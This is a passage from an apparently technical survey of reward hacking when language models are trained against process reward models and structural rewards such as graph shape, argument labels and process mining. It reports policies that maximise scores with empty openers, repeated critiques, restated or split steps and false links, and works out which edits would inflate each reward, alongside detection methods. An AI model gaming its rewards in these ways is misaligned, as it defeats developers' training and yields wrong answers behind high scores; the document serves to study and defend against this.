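With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the minimum rule, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 updates, and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every question with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." It makes no mathematical claim, so a scorer that looks for the first error finds none. Language-model judges accepted almost the same opener as a correct answer in tests by Zhao and colleagues, but the weakness there was different because the judges could compare the response with a reference answer, which this PRM did not have.

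The two runs show that a PRM's score can approach its maximum while almost every answer is wrong. They don't show that training against a PRM harmed a capable model. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3% to 4% means about one right answer, and a policy of this size had very little accuracy to lose. When right answers are this rare, a policy also has few sound solutions to learn from. Gao's experiment is better evidence of harm, because that policy's accuracy fell from 24.90% to 11.16%.

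### A critic that repeated its criticisms

The clearest example of literal repetition comes from a run that did not involve solving mathematics problems. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models as critics that compare two responses, write down their strengths and faults, and choose the better one. A critic can often guess right for bad reasons because there are only two choices, so the researchers added a reward for making the same points as a human critic. A critic earned 1 point for the right choice, plus a bonus if its critique was similar enough to the human one, and nothing for the wrong choice.

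At first they measured similarity by recall, the share of the human's points that the critic also made. Extra points can't lower recall, so the critic learned to make a great many. Its reward rose, but its benchmark performance fell.

The researchers switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the critic's points that match a human's. If the human made two points and the critic makes ten, including both, the critic has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.2, so its F1 score is 0.33. The bonus required a score above 0.5, so a long list of guesses no longer earned it.

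Late in extended training runs, however, the critic raised its score another way, by repeating the same critique. Responses became excessively long, and the bonus kept rising while the critic made the right choice less often. Wang and colleagues don't explain how repetition raised the score, but the scorer may have counted each copy as a match. If a critic makes three points and one matches one of the human's two, its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1/2 and its F1 score is 0.40. If it then writes the matching point twice more and each copy counts, recall stays at 1/2 but precision rises to 3/5 and F1 to 0.55, enough for the bonus.

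The researchers tried to fix this by changing the prompt for GPT-5-mini, the language model that computed the similarity. They told the model to check first whether the critic had made the same argument several times. In describing this change, they do not report how well it worked by itself. A 7-billion-parameter critic trained with the bonus outperformed one trained without it on all seven benchmarks, by an average of 1.9 percentage points. The comparison with mathematics traces is limited because the repeated units were points in a critique, not steps that lead to an answer.

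### Rewarding the chance that no step has failed

Repetition also appeared in mathematics. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B against several step scorers, including an ordinary PRM and PQM, which learns to rank the steps of a trace relative to one another. With both of these, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the policy's output became very long. The policies had shifted from writing useful steps to repeating themselves. The researchers computed a repeat score from 0 to 1, based on how often the same sequences of words recur, and it came close to its maximum.

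Their alternative, conditional reward modelling (CRM), changes what the scorer estimates. For each step t, it estimates h(t), the probability that the reasoning goes wrong at this step if it was still on course before. Going wrong means reaching a point from which the trace can no longer arrive at the right answer. The probability that the trace is still on course after T steps is then a product:

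S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

The reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)), so the rewards for the whole trace sum to log S(T). No step can earn more than zero. Because the total is the logarithm of a product, CRM resists restated and split steps as the product rule does, while still rewarding each step separately.

The formula alone doesn't rule out an empty answer. An opener with a 0.99 chance of being harmless would get a reward of −0.01, almost the highest possible. Any protection must come from how the scorer is trained. Zhang and colleagues train it to raise S(T) for traces that end in the right answer and lower it for the others, and to locate the first wrong step. The table compares policies trained with the different rewards. The averages cover the same five benchmarks as the PURE experiments.

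| Reward | MATH-500 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 71.6% | 41.6% |
| PQM | 72.0% | 41.2% |
| PURE, PRM only | 76.0% | 48.0% |
| CRM | 77.8% | 53.6% |
| Right answers only | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| PURE and right answers | 82.4% | 51.4% |
| CRM and right answers | 80.4% | 54.3% |

CRM did better than the other step scorers when no program checked the answers, and the model trained with it did not become repetitive. Its lead over rewarding right answers alone is less certain. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, CRM scored 43.3% by itself but 33.3% when combined with rewards for right answers, a difference of three problems that probably reflects chance. Excluding that benchmark reduces CRM's lead over right answers alone from 4.5 points to 2.3. PURE's average of 48.0% is close to the 48.3% in Cheng's own experiments, which makes the comparison with PURE more credible.

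Zhang and colleagues also counted phrases such as "rethink" and "let's check" as a measure of self-reflection. These phrases became more frequent in the CRM policy's traces as its accuracy improved, and barely increased with the PRM or PQM. Since accuracy rose too, the CRM policy's increase is not evidence of padding, but a count of phrases can't distinguish a policy that checks its work from one that only writes that it is checking.

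### Using the scorer only to find the first mistake

Another fix takes most of the scoring away from the PRM. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, note that benchmarks usually test whether PRMs can find the first wrong step, while training treats every score as a quantity to maximise. Their method, VPPO, uses the PRM only to find that step, and only when the final answer is wrong. The steps before the mistake then earn α, a fixed number between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1, with no step rewards.

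Suppose α is 0.5 and the policy writes four traces of equal length. One is right, and the other three are wrong but sound for the first 34% of their text. The average credit per token is 1 for the right trace and 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.17 for each wrong one, so the group average is about 0.38. Training subtracts this average from every token's credit. Tokens in the right trace then receive +0.62, while tokens in the wrong traces receive +0.12 before the mistake and −0.38 from the mistake onwards. Rewarding only right answers would have given all the tokens in the wrong traces the same negative credit.

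The 34% figure comes from 3,000 wrong traces that Liu and colleagues examined, 88% of which contained at least one correct step before the first mistake. In a separate test, they used the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. For eight of the problems that a model had failed in all 32 attempts, it could reach the right answer by continuing from the correct beginning of a failed attempt. Penalising those beginnings would therefore discourage some useful work.

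VPPO limits the gain from padding because extra steps add no reward to a right answer, and the steps before the first mistake in a wrong answer earn α in total, however many there are. An earlier method that Liu and colleagues use for comparison bases the reward for a wrong answer on the share of steps that come before the first mistake. If three of six steps come before it, adding three restatements at the start would raise the share from 50% to 67%, as would splitting each of the three correct steps in two. Neither change would raise the reward under VPPO, but restatements before the mistake still share the positive credit, so training doesn't discourage them. Liu and colleagues report higher accuracy with VPPO than with rewards for right answers alone or with earlier PRM methods, both on single attempts and on the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. These results don't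 by themselves show how often the policy restated or split steps.

### Sorting the behaviours

The table sorts the behaviours in these runs by the definitions used for restatement, step fragmentation and connective padding.

| Run | What the policy learned to write | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, raw step scores | Many short, empty steps | None of the three |
| Cheng and colleagues, sum | Plans without solutions | None of the three |
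| Cheng and colleagues, baseline per step | The whole solution as one step | None (the reverse of fragmentation) |
| Cheng and colleagues, PRM only | "Thank you." or nothing | None of the three |
| Cheng and colleagues, doubled step scores | Long, repetitive answers, some in near-synonyms | Restatement |
| Tiwari and colleagues, Skywork | Elaborate but flawed solutions | Unclear, possibly some connective padding |
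| Tiwari and colleagues, Qwen | One opening sentence | None of the three |
| Wang and colleagues, recall | Too many different criticisms | None of the three |
| Wang and colleagues, F1 score | Identical criticisms | Restatement |
| Zhang and colleagues, PRM and PQM | Long, repetitive output | Restatement |

Gao's run is the hardest to classify. The policy gained reward by adding steps, as in fragmentation, but fragmentation divides a claim, and a step that consists of "Solve" or "nothing" contains no claim. Some might also count it as restatement, based on the researchers' description. The *ScalePRM* run mentioned earlier, in which models broke simple operations into too many sub-steps, fits the definition of fragmentation better than anything in the table.

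The opening sentence in Tiwari's run is not connective padding either, because no reasoning was left to pad.

### What developers have reported

Developers of widely used models have published little about these behaviours. According to Cheng and colleagues, DeepSeek's report on its R1 reasoning model lists PRMs as an unsuccessful attempt. That explains why DeepSeek preferred to reward right answers, but it doesn't show that a policy restated steps, split them or added connectives.

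Gao and colleagues name two released models that other developers trained with learned scorers. Qwen2.5-Math used a whole-answer scorer to supplement the reward for right answers, and DeepSeekMath-7B-RL used normalised scores. Scores of that kind reduced Gao's small policy to 12.36% after five epochs, but DeepSeekMath-7B-RL reaches 52.4% on MATH in the same paper, so normalised scores don't always lead to collapse. Gao's run and the DeepSeekMath run differ in their models, data and length of training, and any of these could explain the different outcomes.

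No developer appears to have published an account of restated steps, split steps or padding with connectives in a production model. The critic that repeated itself was a research model from a team at Alibaba. The mathematics policies in the runs above had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use. Developers may have avoided these exploits by rewarding right answers, or may have fixed them without publishing the details.

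## Training with rewards for graph shape or argument labels

With rewards for graph shape or argument labels, a program scores how the steps are arranged. The text of a step affects the score only if it changes a label or a link. Unlike a PRM, the program doesn't estimate whether the step is right. The formulas are short enough that a reader can work out before training which edits would raise the reward.

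### A reward computed from a graph

In *Graph Reasoning Paradigm*, Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to write their reasoning directly as a graph. Each point has a number, a line of text and a list of the earlier points it depends on, called its parents. The models put these points inside labelled tags. "Known" marks facts from the question, "generate" a new step, "aggregate" a step that combines several others, and "refine" an improved wording that makes no substantial progress. Three more labels cover reviewing, working backwards and drawing analogies.

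The reward is a weighted sum of five terms, each between 0 and 1, with weights that add up to 1:

- **Format** averages three checks. "Aggregate" and "refine" tags must each hold one point. Known facts must have no parents, aggregates more than one, and refinements exactly one. Points inside the same tag must not depend on each other.
- **Connectivity** is 1/n, where n is the number of separate parts of the graph.
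- **Effective subgraph** is the share of tokens in points that lie on a path from the starting facts to the answer.
- **Reachability** is 1 if such a path exists and 0 otherwise.
- **Reverse search** starts at the answer, follows the arrows backwards and gives the share of points it reaches.

The reward in reinforcement learning uses only the graph's shape and the labels, so it doesn't test whether a point follows from its parents. Liu and colleagues had the model Qwen3-Max check this when they built the examples for the first stage of training, by comparing each point with its parents.

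### Two premises and a conclusion

The end of the jar question can be drawn as a small graph, with arrows from the premises "a is 6" and "b is 4" to the conclusion "a + b = 10". The table shows how each exploit changes this graph. The values are calculated from the formulas, assuming that the policy chooses the labels that earn the highest reward.

| Version | Points | Links | Longest path | Separate parts | Reward terms that change |
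|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | none (all are 1) |
| Restatement between premises and conclusion | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | none |
| Restatement that leads nowhere | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | effective subgraph and reverse search fall |
| Restatement without any links | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | these two and connectivity fall |
| Conclusion split into "a + b = 6 + 4" and "6 + 4 = 10" | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | none |
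| False "therefore" from a to b | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | none |

No edit raises the reward, because the plain graph already earns the maximum. But the restatement between premises and conclusion, the split and the false "therefore" would each double a reward for the longest path.

The restatement and the split also produce graphs of the same shape, in which two premises lead to a middle point that leads to the conclusion. A real intermediate result would produce that shape too, so a formula based only on the arrows can't distinguish the three, whatever its weights.

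The false "therefore" goes unpenalised only if the policy also relabels the step. If "b is 4" keeps the label "known" but now has a parent, the format term falls. The policy can avoid this by moving "b is 4" into its own "generate" tag.

### What a dead end makes worth adding

Padding raises the score once the graph contains a point that doesn't lead to the conclusion. If the policy also works out "a − b = 2" and never uses it, one point in four is a dead end, so reverse search gives 0.75. If all points are equally long, the effective subgraph term is also 0.75. Two restatements on the way to the conclusion would raise both terms to 5/6, or 0.83, because the unused step would make up a smaller share of the trace. The effective subgraph term counts tokens, so a long restatement would raise it more than a short one.

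The policy can raise its score more easily by adding the number of the abandoned point to the conclusion's list of parents, since it writes these lists itself. This returns both terms to 1 without any new text. It is the graph version of a false "therefore", and it earns more reward than the two restatements. The policy could also delete the dead end, which has the same effect on the score and makes the trace shorter.

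An example from Liu and colleagues shows how this reward can penalize honest reasoning. In its 18-node graph, node 17 checks a division and node 18 then adds up the results. Node 18 doesn't list the check among its parents, so reverse search reaches only 17 of the 18 nodes and the score is 0.94. The policy would get the full score of 1 if it claimed that the sum depends on the check, or if it skipped the check.

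### Keeping shape below correctness

To stop well-formed wrong answers from scoring well, Liu and colleagues compare right answers only with right answers and wrong ones only with wrong ones. If ā is the share of right answers in the group and r is a trace's graph reward, the advantages are

right answer: (1 − ā) + max(0, r − average r of the right answers)

wrong answer: −ā + min(0, r − average r of the wrong answers)

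Suppose two of four answers are right, with graph rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, and the two wrong ones have graph rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. The right answers receive advantages of 0.6 and 0.5, and the wrong ones receive −0.5 and −0.7, so the wrong answer with a perfect graph gets no credit for it. When all four answers are right, however, ā is 1 and the advantages depend only on the graph reward. The rule prevents shape from outweighing correctness, but a policy can still earn credit for the shape of answers it already gets right.

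The table gives accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter model, in percent.

| Training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on graphs, no reinforcement learning | 81.60 | 75.00 | 40.00 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 88.75 | 79.85 | 43.80 |
| Full method | 91.20 | 82.50 | 46.67 |
| Full method without reachability | 87.45 | 79.30 | 40.15 |
| Full method without reachability and reverse search | 83.12 | 76.55 | 35.80 |
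| Full method with ordinary GRPO advantages | 84.15 | 76.20 | 32.50 |

The full method beat ordinary GRPO by about three points on each benchmark. The last three rows are more informative about gaming. Each of these variants keeps at least part of the graph reward, but did worse than ordinary GRPO on all three benchmarks. With ordinary advantages, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell below its level before reinforcement learning. One would expect these results if the policy improved its graphs at the expense of its answers, the failure that Liu and colleagues designed their rule to prevent. But accuracy figures can't show whether the policies restated steps, split them or added false connections.

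Trace lengths suggest that the policy did not mainly pad its reasoning. The average length on AIME 2024 was 7,040 with the full method, 11,200 without the connectivity term, and 22,500 without both connectivity and effective subgraph. Accuracy was slightly higher with the shorter traces. Leaving out dead ends was evidently easier for the policy than diluting them with padding. A false arrow adds hardly any text, so trace length can't show whether the policy drew false arrows.

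### A reward for returning to earlier kinds of step

*SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph whose points are kinds of step instead of claims. A small model converts each step into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a clustering program groups similar steps. For mathematics, a trace of M steps gets about √M groups. Whenever two consecutive steps belong to different groups, the program links those groups. Repeated moves between the same two groups count once, and the links have no direction.

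The reward favours small-world networks, in which the neighbours of a point tend to be linked to each other and every point is a few links from any other. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which traces with this property were right more often. The formula is

structure reward = C/2 + 1/(1 + L)

C is the share of a group's neighbour pairs that are linked, averaged over all groups with at least two neighbours. L is the average number of links on the shortest route between two groups.

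Suppose a trace moves from set-up to calculation to checking. Calculation is the only group with two neighbours, and those neighbours are not linked, so C is 0. The shortest routes between the three pairs of groups have 1, 1 and 2 links, so L is 4/3 and the reward is 3/7, or 0.43. If the policy adds a final step that resembles the set-up, the three groups form a triangle. C and L both become 1, and the reward rises to its maximum of 1.0. A line that restates the question could be enough, if the clustering program puts it in the same group as the opening steps and leaves the other groups unchanged.

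The other exploits gain less by this calculation. Splitting a step adds no link if both halves fall into the same group. Enough splitting also raises the number of groups, and four groups in a chain score only 0.375. Adding "therefore" has no direct effect because links come from the order of the steps, so it could matter only by moving a step into another group.

Longer traces can also reach the maximum. A trace of 100 steps would have about ten groups, which allow 45 different links. Covering all 45 links takes 49 moves between groups, and the trace has 99 moves from one step to the next. The policy could therefore earn the maximum by visiting the groups in a suitable order, whatever it concluded.

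### What SARL did in training

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with SARL on 933 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, without using the correct answers. With GRPO, this raised average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks from 64.51% to 72.16%, while rewarding correct answers raised it to 71.66%. These are single runs, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that small differences are significant. The gap was larger with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where SARL raised the average from 18.70% to 20.65% and rewarding correct answers raised it to 23.34%.

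In one printed problem, the untrained policy wrote 11 steps, eight of which were verification. Its response scored 0.43 and gave a wrong answer. After training, the policy used four kinds of step with all six possible links between them, which scores 1.0, and got the answer right in 722 tokens instead of 982. The average response also became shorter, falling from 5,737 tokens to 4,588, although training on right answers shortened responses further, to 4,034.

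The AIME 2025 figures are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues write that the untrained model used only about 21 steps there and that SARL encouraged much deeper deliberation, which implies more steps. Yet the average response shrank from 7,728 to 6,985 tokens, so if the number of steps did rise, the average step became shorter. The policy may have learned to reason more concisely, or it may have split its reasoning into smaller pieces.

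Open-ended questions have no answer key, which would make gaming harder to notice. For these questions, Wang and colleagues used language models to judge quality on WildBench, a collection of requests from real users. The version trained with PPO scored higher than the untrained model with all three judges, but the gain was 10.35 points with GPT-4o and only 4.93 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.36 with Claude Sonnet 5.

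### How Wang and colleagues tested for gaming

To test the effect of maximizing the structure reward through selection, Wang and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems from both the untrained and the trained policy. They then chose the response with the highest structure reward from pools of different sizes.

| Pool size | Untrained: structure reward | Untrained: accuracy | Trained: structure reward | Trained: accuracy |
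|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.165 | 22.97% | 0.354 | 41.90% |
| 32 | 0.379 | 44.47% | 0.713 | 59.40% |
| 256 | 0.473 | 50.00% | 0.817 | 60.00% |

Accuracy didn't fall as the pool of responses grew, which suggests that high scores didn't come mostly from empty structure. But beyond a certain level, accuracy barely improved as structure did. Between 32 and 256 responses, the trained policy's structure reward rose by 0.104 and its accuracy by only 0.6 points. Always picking a correct answer when the pool contained one would have given 80% accuracy at 256 responses.

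The strong gains at the lower end may have little to do with small-world networks. Training capped responses at 8,192 tokens, and the untrained model averaged 7,728 on these problems. If the test used the same cap, many responses would have stopped before reaching an answer, and their unfinished reasoning might have earned little structure reward. Choosing the response with the best structure would then partly mean choosing one that had finished, which would still be useful to reward.

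Wang and colleagues also checked whether the trained policy had linked every group to every other, and found such complete graphs in only 0.143% of its 7,680 responses. However, the rate at which traces returned to an earlier kind of step rose from 0.200 to 0.438, as the triangle calculation predicts. These statistics do not distinguish returning to check a calculation from returning to restate it, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not establish whether the reasoning is faithful.

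### Labels for the parts of an argument

*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) scores a reasoning trace by the role each sentence plays in an argument. Most of the roles come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. A claim is what someone argues for, data are the facts it rests on, a warrant connects the data to the claim, and backing supports the warrant. Qualifiers express uncertainty, and rebuttals raise objections. The other two roles, monitoring one's own progress and evaluating a result, come from psychology.

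A classifier gives each sentence zero or more of these eight labels. It was trained on about 100,000 sentences labelled by GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 400 sentences labelled by researchers, its average F1 score was 0.666. It did best on qualifiers (0.821), which have clear verbal cues, and worst on warrants (0.547), which often leave the inference implicit. Some roles should therefore be easier than others for a policy to imitate or avoid through wording alone.

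The score combines two parts:

TRACE = 0.7 × state validity + 0.3 × transition coherence

State validity is an average over sentences. A sentence earns 1 if its labels match one of ten permitted combinations, such as claim alone or backing with evaluation, and less if they match only partly. A claim with a qualifier gets 0.5. Transition coherence depends on moves between neighbouring sentences:

transition coherence = ½ × ((good moves − bad moves) / all moves + 1)

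Moves from data or backing to a claim count as good, as do moves from a claim to backing. Moves between monitoring and qualifiers count as bad because Kim and Yang treat them as hesitation. Neutral moves count only toward the total.

A trace that alternates between claim and backing therefore scores exactly 1.0, because every sentence counts as valid and every move counts as good. The claims can be false, irrelevant or repeated, as long as the classifier keeps giving them these labels.

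Kim and Yang found that the average score correlated strongly with accuracy (0.74) across seven models and 39 benchmarks. Part of that correlation reflects selection, because they tried many combinations of good and bad moves and kept the one with the highest correlation. Right answers averaged only 0.038 to 0.071 higher than wrong ones, depending on the field. A model's average score on a benchmark was mostly between 0.45 and 0.75. A policy that raised its score from 0.65 to 1.0 by changing the form of its sentences would gain 0.35, roughly five to nine times the difference between right and wrong answers.

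### What the length term adds

In training, Kim and Yang add 2.0 for a right answer and a length term:

length term = (2/π) × arctan(0.2 × number of sentences)

The length term rises quickly at first and never reaches 1. It is 0.70 for ten sentences, 0.84 for 20 and 0.92 for 40. Turning ten sentences into 20 adds about 0.14 to the reward, while a right answer adds 2.0. Because the length term and TRACE can each add at most 1, no wrong answer can outscore a right one.

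The length term matters much more for short traces, as the jar question shows. The labels in the table are assumptions about what the classifier would choose, and the scores are calculations.

| Version | Labels | TRACE | Length term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | data, data, claim | 0.925 | 0.344 | 1.269 |
| Restated before the answer | data, data, data, claim | 0.900 | 0.430 | 1.330 |
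| Restated after the answer | data, data, claim, backing | 0.950 | 0.430 | 1.380 |
| Fragmented | data, data, data, data, claim | 0.888 | 0.500 | 1.388 |
| Padded with "therefore" and "hence" | claim, claim, claim | 0.850 | 0.344 | 1.194 |

With the TRACE score alone, most of the edits lower the reward, except a restatement that follows the answer and is mistaken for backing. With the length term added, restating and splitting both raise the reward, and splitting raises it most. Added connectives lower the total if they cause data to be labeled as claims, because a move from one claim to another is scored only as neutral.

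The bonus for a right answer doesn't remove this incentive. Kim and Yang sampled four traces per question. If a policy answers a question correctly 85% of the time, all four traces are right in about half of the groups (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52). The traces in those groups all get the same bonus, so their advantages depend only on form and length. The training also had no penalty for drifting from the original policy.

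### What training with TRACE did

Kim and Yang trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K and tested it there and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

| Reward | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 74.75% | 55.80% |
| Right answers and length | 77.86% | 57.93% |
| Right answers, length and TRACE | 84.69% | 59.90% |

The structural term added almost seven points on GSM8K and two on ARC-Challenge. Kim and Yang kept the two trained policies' outputs at comparable lengths, so extra text is unlikely to explain the difference. The table doesn't support their suggestion that longer reasoning also helped by itself, because no run rewarded only correct answers. The three-point difference between the first two rows could come entirely from that reward.

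In preliminary runs without the reward for right answers, the policy gamed the remaining rewards. With the TRACE reward alone, it wrote very short traces that made a single claim, added minimal evidence and expressed no doubt. Both parts of the TRACE formula are averages, so two well-chosen sentences can score as high as 50 sentences. With rewards for TRACE and length, the policy wrote enough sentences and arranged them well, but their content was factually irrelevant. Adding the reward for right answers reduced both problems.

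These observations are direct evidence that a policy can learn to satisfy a label-based reward without reasoning about the question. Kim and Yang report no counts or rates, so the number of traces that failed in each way and the amount of gaming left in the final policy are unknown. They also do not say whether the irrelevant text contained restatements or split claims. Neither result is strictly connective padding, because the main fault was the content of the sentences, not words added to otherwise sound sentences.

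### Matching the order of a teacher's activities

Another way to score labels is to compare them with a better model's. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method that companies use to check whether, say, a loan was handled according to the prescribed steps. A language model turns each trace into a sequence of activities from a list of 20, such as "formulate strategy", "apply known formula" and "verify with example". A mining algorithm turns the policy's sequence into a process model, a diagram of the orders in which activities can occur. The reward measures how well that diagram fits the teacher model DeepSeek-R1's sequence.

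The reward is the F1 score of fitness and precision, so it is high only when both are high. Fitness falls when the policy's diagram and the teacher's sequence need corrections to match. Precision falls when the diagram allows activities at points where the teacher did something else.

Suppose the teacher formulates a strategy, applies a formula, simplifies and verifies. A policy that does the same scores 1. If it restates the simplified result and the language model labels this as a second simplification, the mining algorithm will normally draw a loop. The teacher's sequence still fits the diagram, so fitness stays at 1. But the diagram allows either another simplification or verification after the first simplification, so precision drops to 0.875 and the reward to 0.933. Ten restatements produce the same loop and reward, so by this calculation only the first one lowers the reward.

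A policy can score higher by imitating an activity it has left out. In this example, fitness would fall to 6/7, or 0.857, without the verification. A sentence that only announces a check would bring it back to 1 if the language model labelled that sentence as verification. Lee and colleagues got nearly identical accuracy with three different labelling models, but that comparison can't show how easily a sentence that does no checking would be labelled as verification.

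Their comparison of the two components also tests for gaming. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 240 updates with fitness alone, precision alone or both. They expected fitness alone to encourage as many activities as possible, since it penalises missing steps, and the traces did become longer. Precision alone made them shorter, and using both gave a length in between. This is good evidence that a policy responds to what the formula rewards. Length doesn't show whether the extra activities were useful, though using either component alone also lowered accuracy.

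The benefit of the full reward depended on the training algorithm. Over five benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 19.9% to 22.5% with GRPO but fell from 22.3% to 20.8% with PPO. The largest gain came with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that treats the whole response as one unit. The paper reports an increase from 17.2% to 32.5%, although the five scores it lists average 30.7%. More than half of the increase to 30.7% comes from one Korean school examination, where accuracy rose from 16.7% to 53.3%.

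Lee and colleagues also replaced the teacher with weaker models. When the teacher's accuracy fell from 94.17% to 67.8%, the policy's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 49.8% to 44.2%. They conclude that the pattern of a solution remains informative even when its answer is wrong. A policy can therefore earn a high structural score by following the pattern of a wrong solution, so training still needs the separate reward for right answers.

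### Rules written as short programs

The simplest rewards need neither a graph nor a classifier. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had the language model Kimi K2 write 50 such rewards as short Python functions over five rounds. They tested each one by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 500 updates, and showed Kimi K2 how the rewards ranked before the next round.

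Every run included three fixed rewards. A correctly tagged response earned 3 points, and each of the four tags added 0.5 if it appeared exactly once or subtracted 1 if it was missing or duplicated. An exactly right number added 3 points, a wrong one subtracted 1.5, and a missing one subtracted 2.5. A well-formed wrong answer therefore scored 3.5 points and a well-formed right one 8, while a response without any tags scored −6.5. Early in training, the policy could gain 10 points through format alone. Once it had learned the tags, every trace in a group would earn the same format points, which would cancel in the comparison. The penalty for duplicated tags also penalizes repeating a whole tagged block, but not repeating lines inside the block.

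The best combination of searched rewards reached 66.0% accuracy on GSM8K. Its F1 score was 0.795, compared with 0.609 for the three fixed rewards. The improvement may be somewhat overstated because Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the candidates on the same test questions that produced these scores. Repeating the training with three seeds gave a similar F1 score of 0.785, so the improvement was not due to chance in a single training run.

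Adding five rewards drawn at random from the search to the fixed rewards had the opposite effect, reducing the F1 score to 0.047. All five were readable programs that had passed automatic checks, and the reward for right answers was still present. Other reward terms can therefore do harm even when correct answers are rewarded. The low score isn't evidence of padding, because it doesn't show what the policy wrote. Ahmadi and colleagues' analysis of the searched rewards also included an audit for reward hacking.

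With rules of this kind, a developer can limit in advance how much reward padding brings. Suppose a rule gives a fixed bonus for at least three lines of working. A two-line trace gets the bonus by adding a line, which may well be a restatement or half of a split step, but lines after the third add no reward. If a policy trained with this rule began writing six lines, the bonus could not explain the last three. TRACE's length term rewards every additional sentence, although by less each time, so some incentive to pad always remains.

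## Detecting the exploits

A developer can tell from a reward's formula which edits would raise it, but still has to find out whether a policy has started making them. The developer can change a finished trace, for example by rephrasing it or removing a step, and score it again, or track statistics such as the number of steps during training. A useful detector needs a low false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest traces that it flags, because good reasoning also contains summaries, short steps and connectives.

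### Rephrasing a trained policy's traces

Tiwari and colleagues used rephrasing to find out how much of their policy's high score came from its wording. The policy, trained against Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, wrote solutions to 2025 AIME problems that it had not seen in training. The researchers then rephrased the solutions, changing words and sentence structure but keeping the mathematics, and scored them again. The score should fall only to the extent that it came from phrases the PRM happens to reward.

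| Traces | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |
| Trained policy, as written | 0.641 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, from 0.246 to 0.641. Rephrasing lowered it by 0.169, to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute that 43% to style and the other 57% to content.

"Content" is too strong a name for the second part, because the policy's accuracy on its training problems never rose above 4%. A restatement also still repeats earlier results after rephrasing, as when "a is 6 and b is 4" becomes "we have 6 for a and 4 for b". Split steps stay split unless the rephrasing joins them. The test can therefore reveal a reliance on wording, but it would count any reward from restating or splitting steps as content.

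Rephrasing does not isolate the effect of connectives, because it changes vocabulary, sentence order and connectives together, and may even add a "therefore". To measure the effect of connectives alone, the researchers would have to delete or replace only those words.

The 43% figure also lacks a control, because the researchers don't report how rephrasing changes the untrained policy's scores. In their earlier editing test, rephrasing ordinary traces lowered the scores from Skywork's larger PRM by 0.02 on average. If it lowers the smaller PRM's scores by the same amount, only 0.149 of the drop is specific to the trained policy, or 38% of the gain. Scores in the earlier test had a standard deviation of 0.05, so the method is better suited to averages over many traces than to judgements about single ones. It requires a model that can rephrase reliably and some traces from before training,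 but no correct answers.

### Three flags for inflated scores

Shihab and colleagues tried three simple detectors on Math-Shepherd, using the edited traces from their stress test and 1,000 honest traces for calibration. S(x) is the PRM's score for the original trace, and S(x′) is its score for the edited one.

- The scorer-plus-critic rule takes the lower of S(x′) and the prompted critic's score, and flags the trace if the result is more than 1.1 times S(x).
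- The length-adjusted rule subtracts 0.02 per step from both scores, and flags the trace if the new score is more than 1.1 times the old one.
- Conformal abstention flags the trace if −S(x′) is greater than q, the 95th percentile of −S among the honest traces.

The last column of the table gives the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random edited trace above a random honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

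| Detector | Restated traces caught | Honest traces flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer plus critic | 19% | 5% | 0.72 |
| Length-adjusted score | 13% | 4% | 0.63 |
| Conformal abstention | 0% | 1% | 0.53 |

Even the best of these would produce mostly false alarms if restatement were uncommon. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 traces and pads 100 of them with restatements. The scorer-plus-critic rule would catch 19 of the padded traces and flag 45 of the other 900, so 70% of its flags would be wrong.

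Conformal abstention caught nothing because it flags the lowest-scoring traces. Its measure, −S(x′), is large only when the score is unusually low, so inflating a trace's score moves it away from the threshold. Reversing the sign would make the rule flag unusually high scores, but that might not help much. A wrong trace whose score rises from 0.4 to 0.6 still looks ordinary, and Shihab and colleagues found that edited traces stayed within the normal range of scores.

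The other two rules compare an edited trace with its original. The researchers had both versions because they made the edits themselves. In training, the policy writes only one trace, which may be padded from the start, so there is no unpadded version to compare it with.

The scorer-plus-critic rule also misses inflated traces in which the critic has found a mistake, and these do the most damage in training. Since the critic's score is either 1 or 0, the lower of the two scores is S(x′) when the critic approves the trace and 0 when it finds a mistake. By this formula, the rule flags only inflated traces that the critic approves, so it can't catch more traces than the edit inflated. Restating inflated 22.4% of Math-Shepherd's scores, so a catch rate of 19% is close to the maximum.

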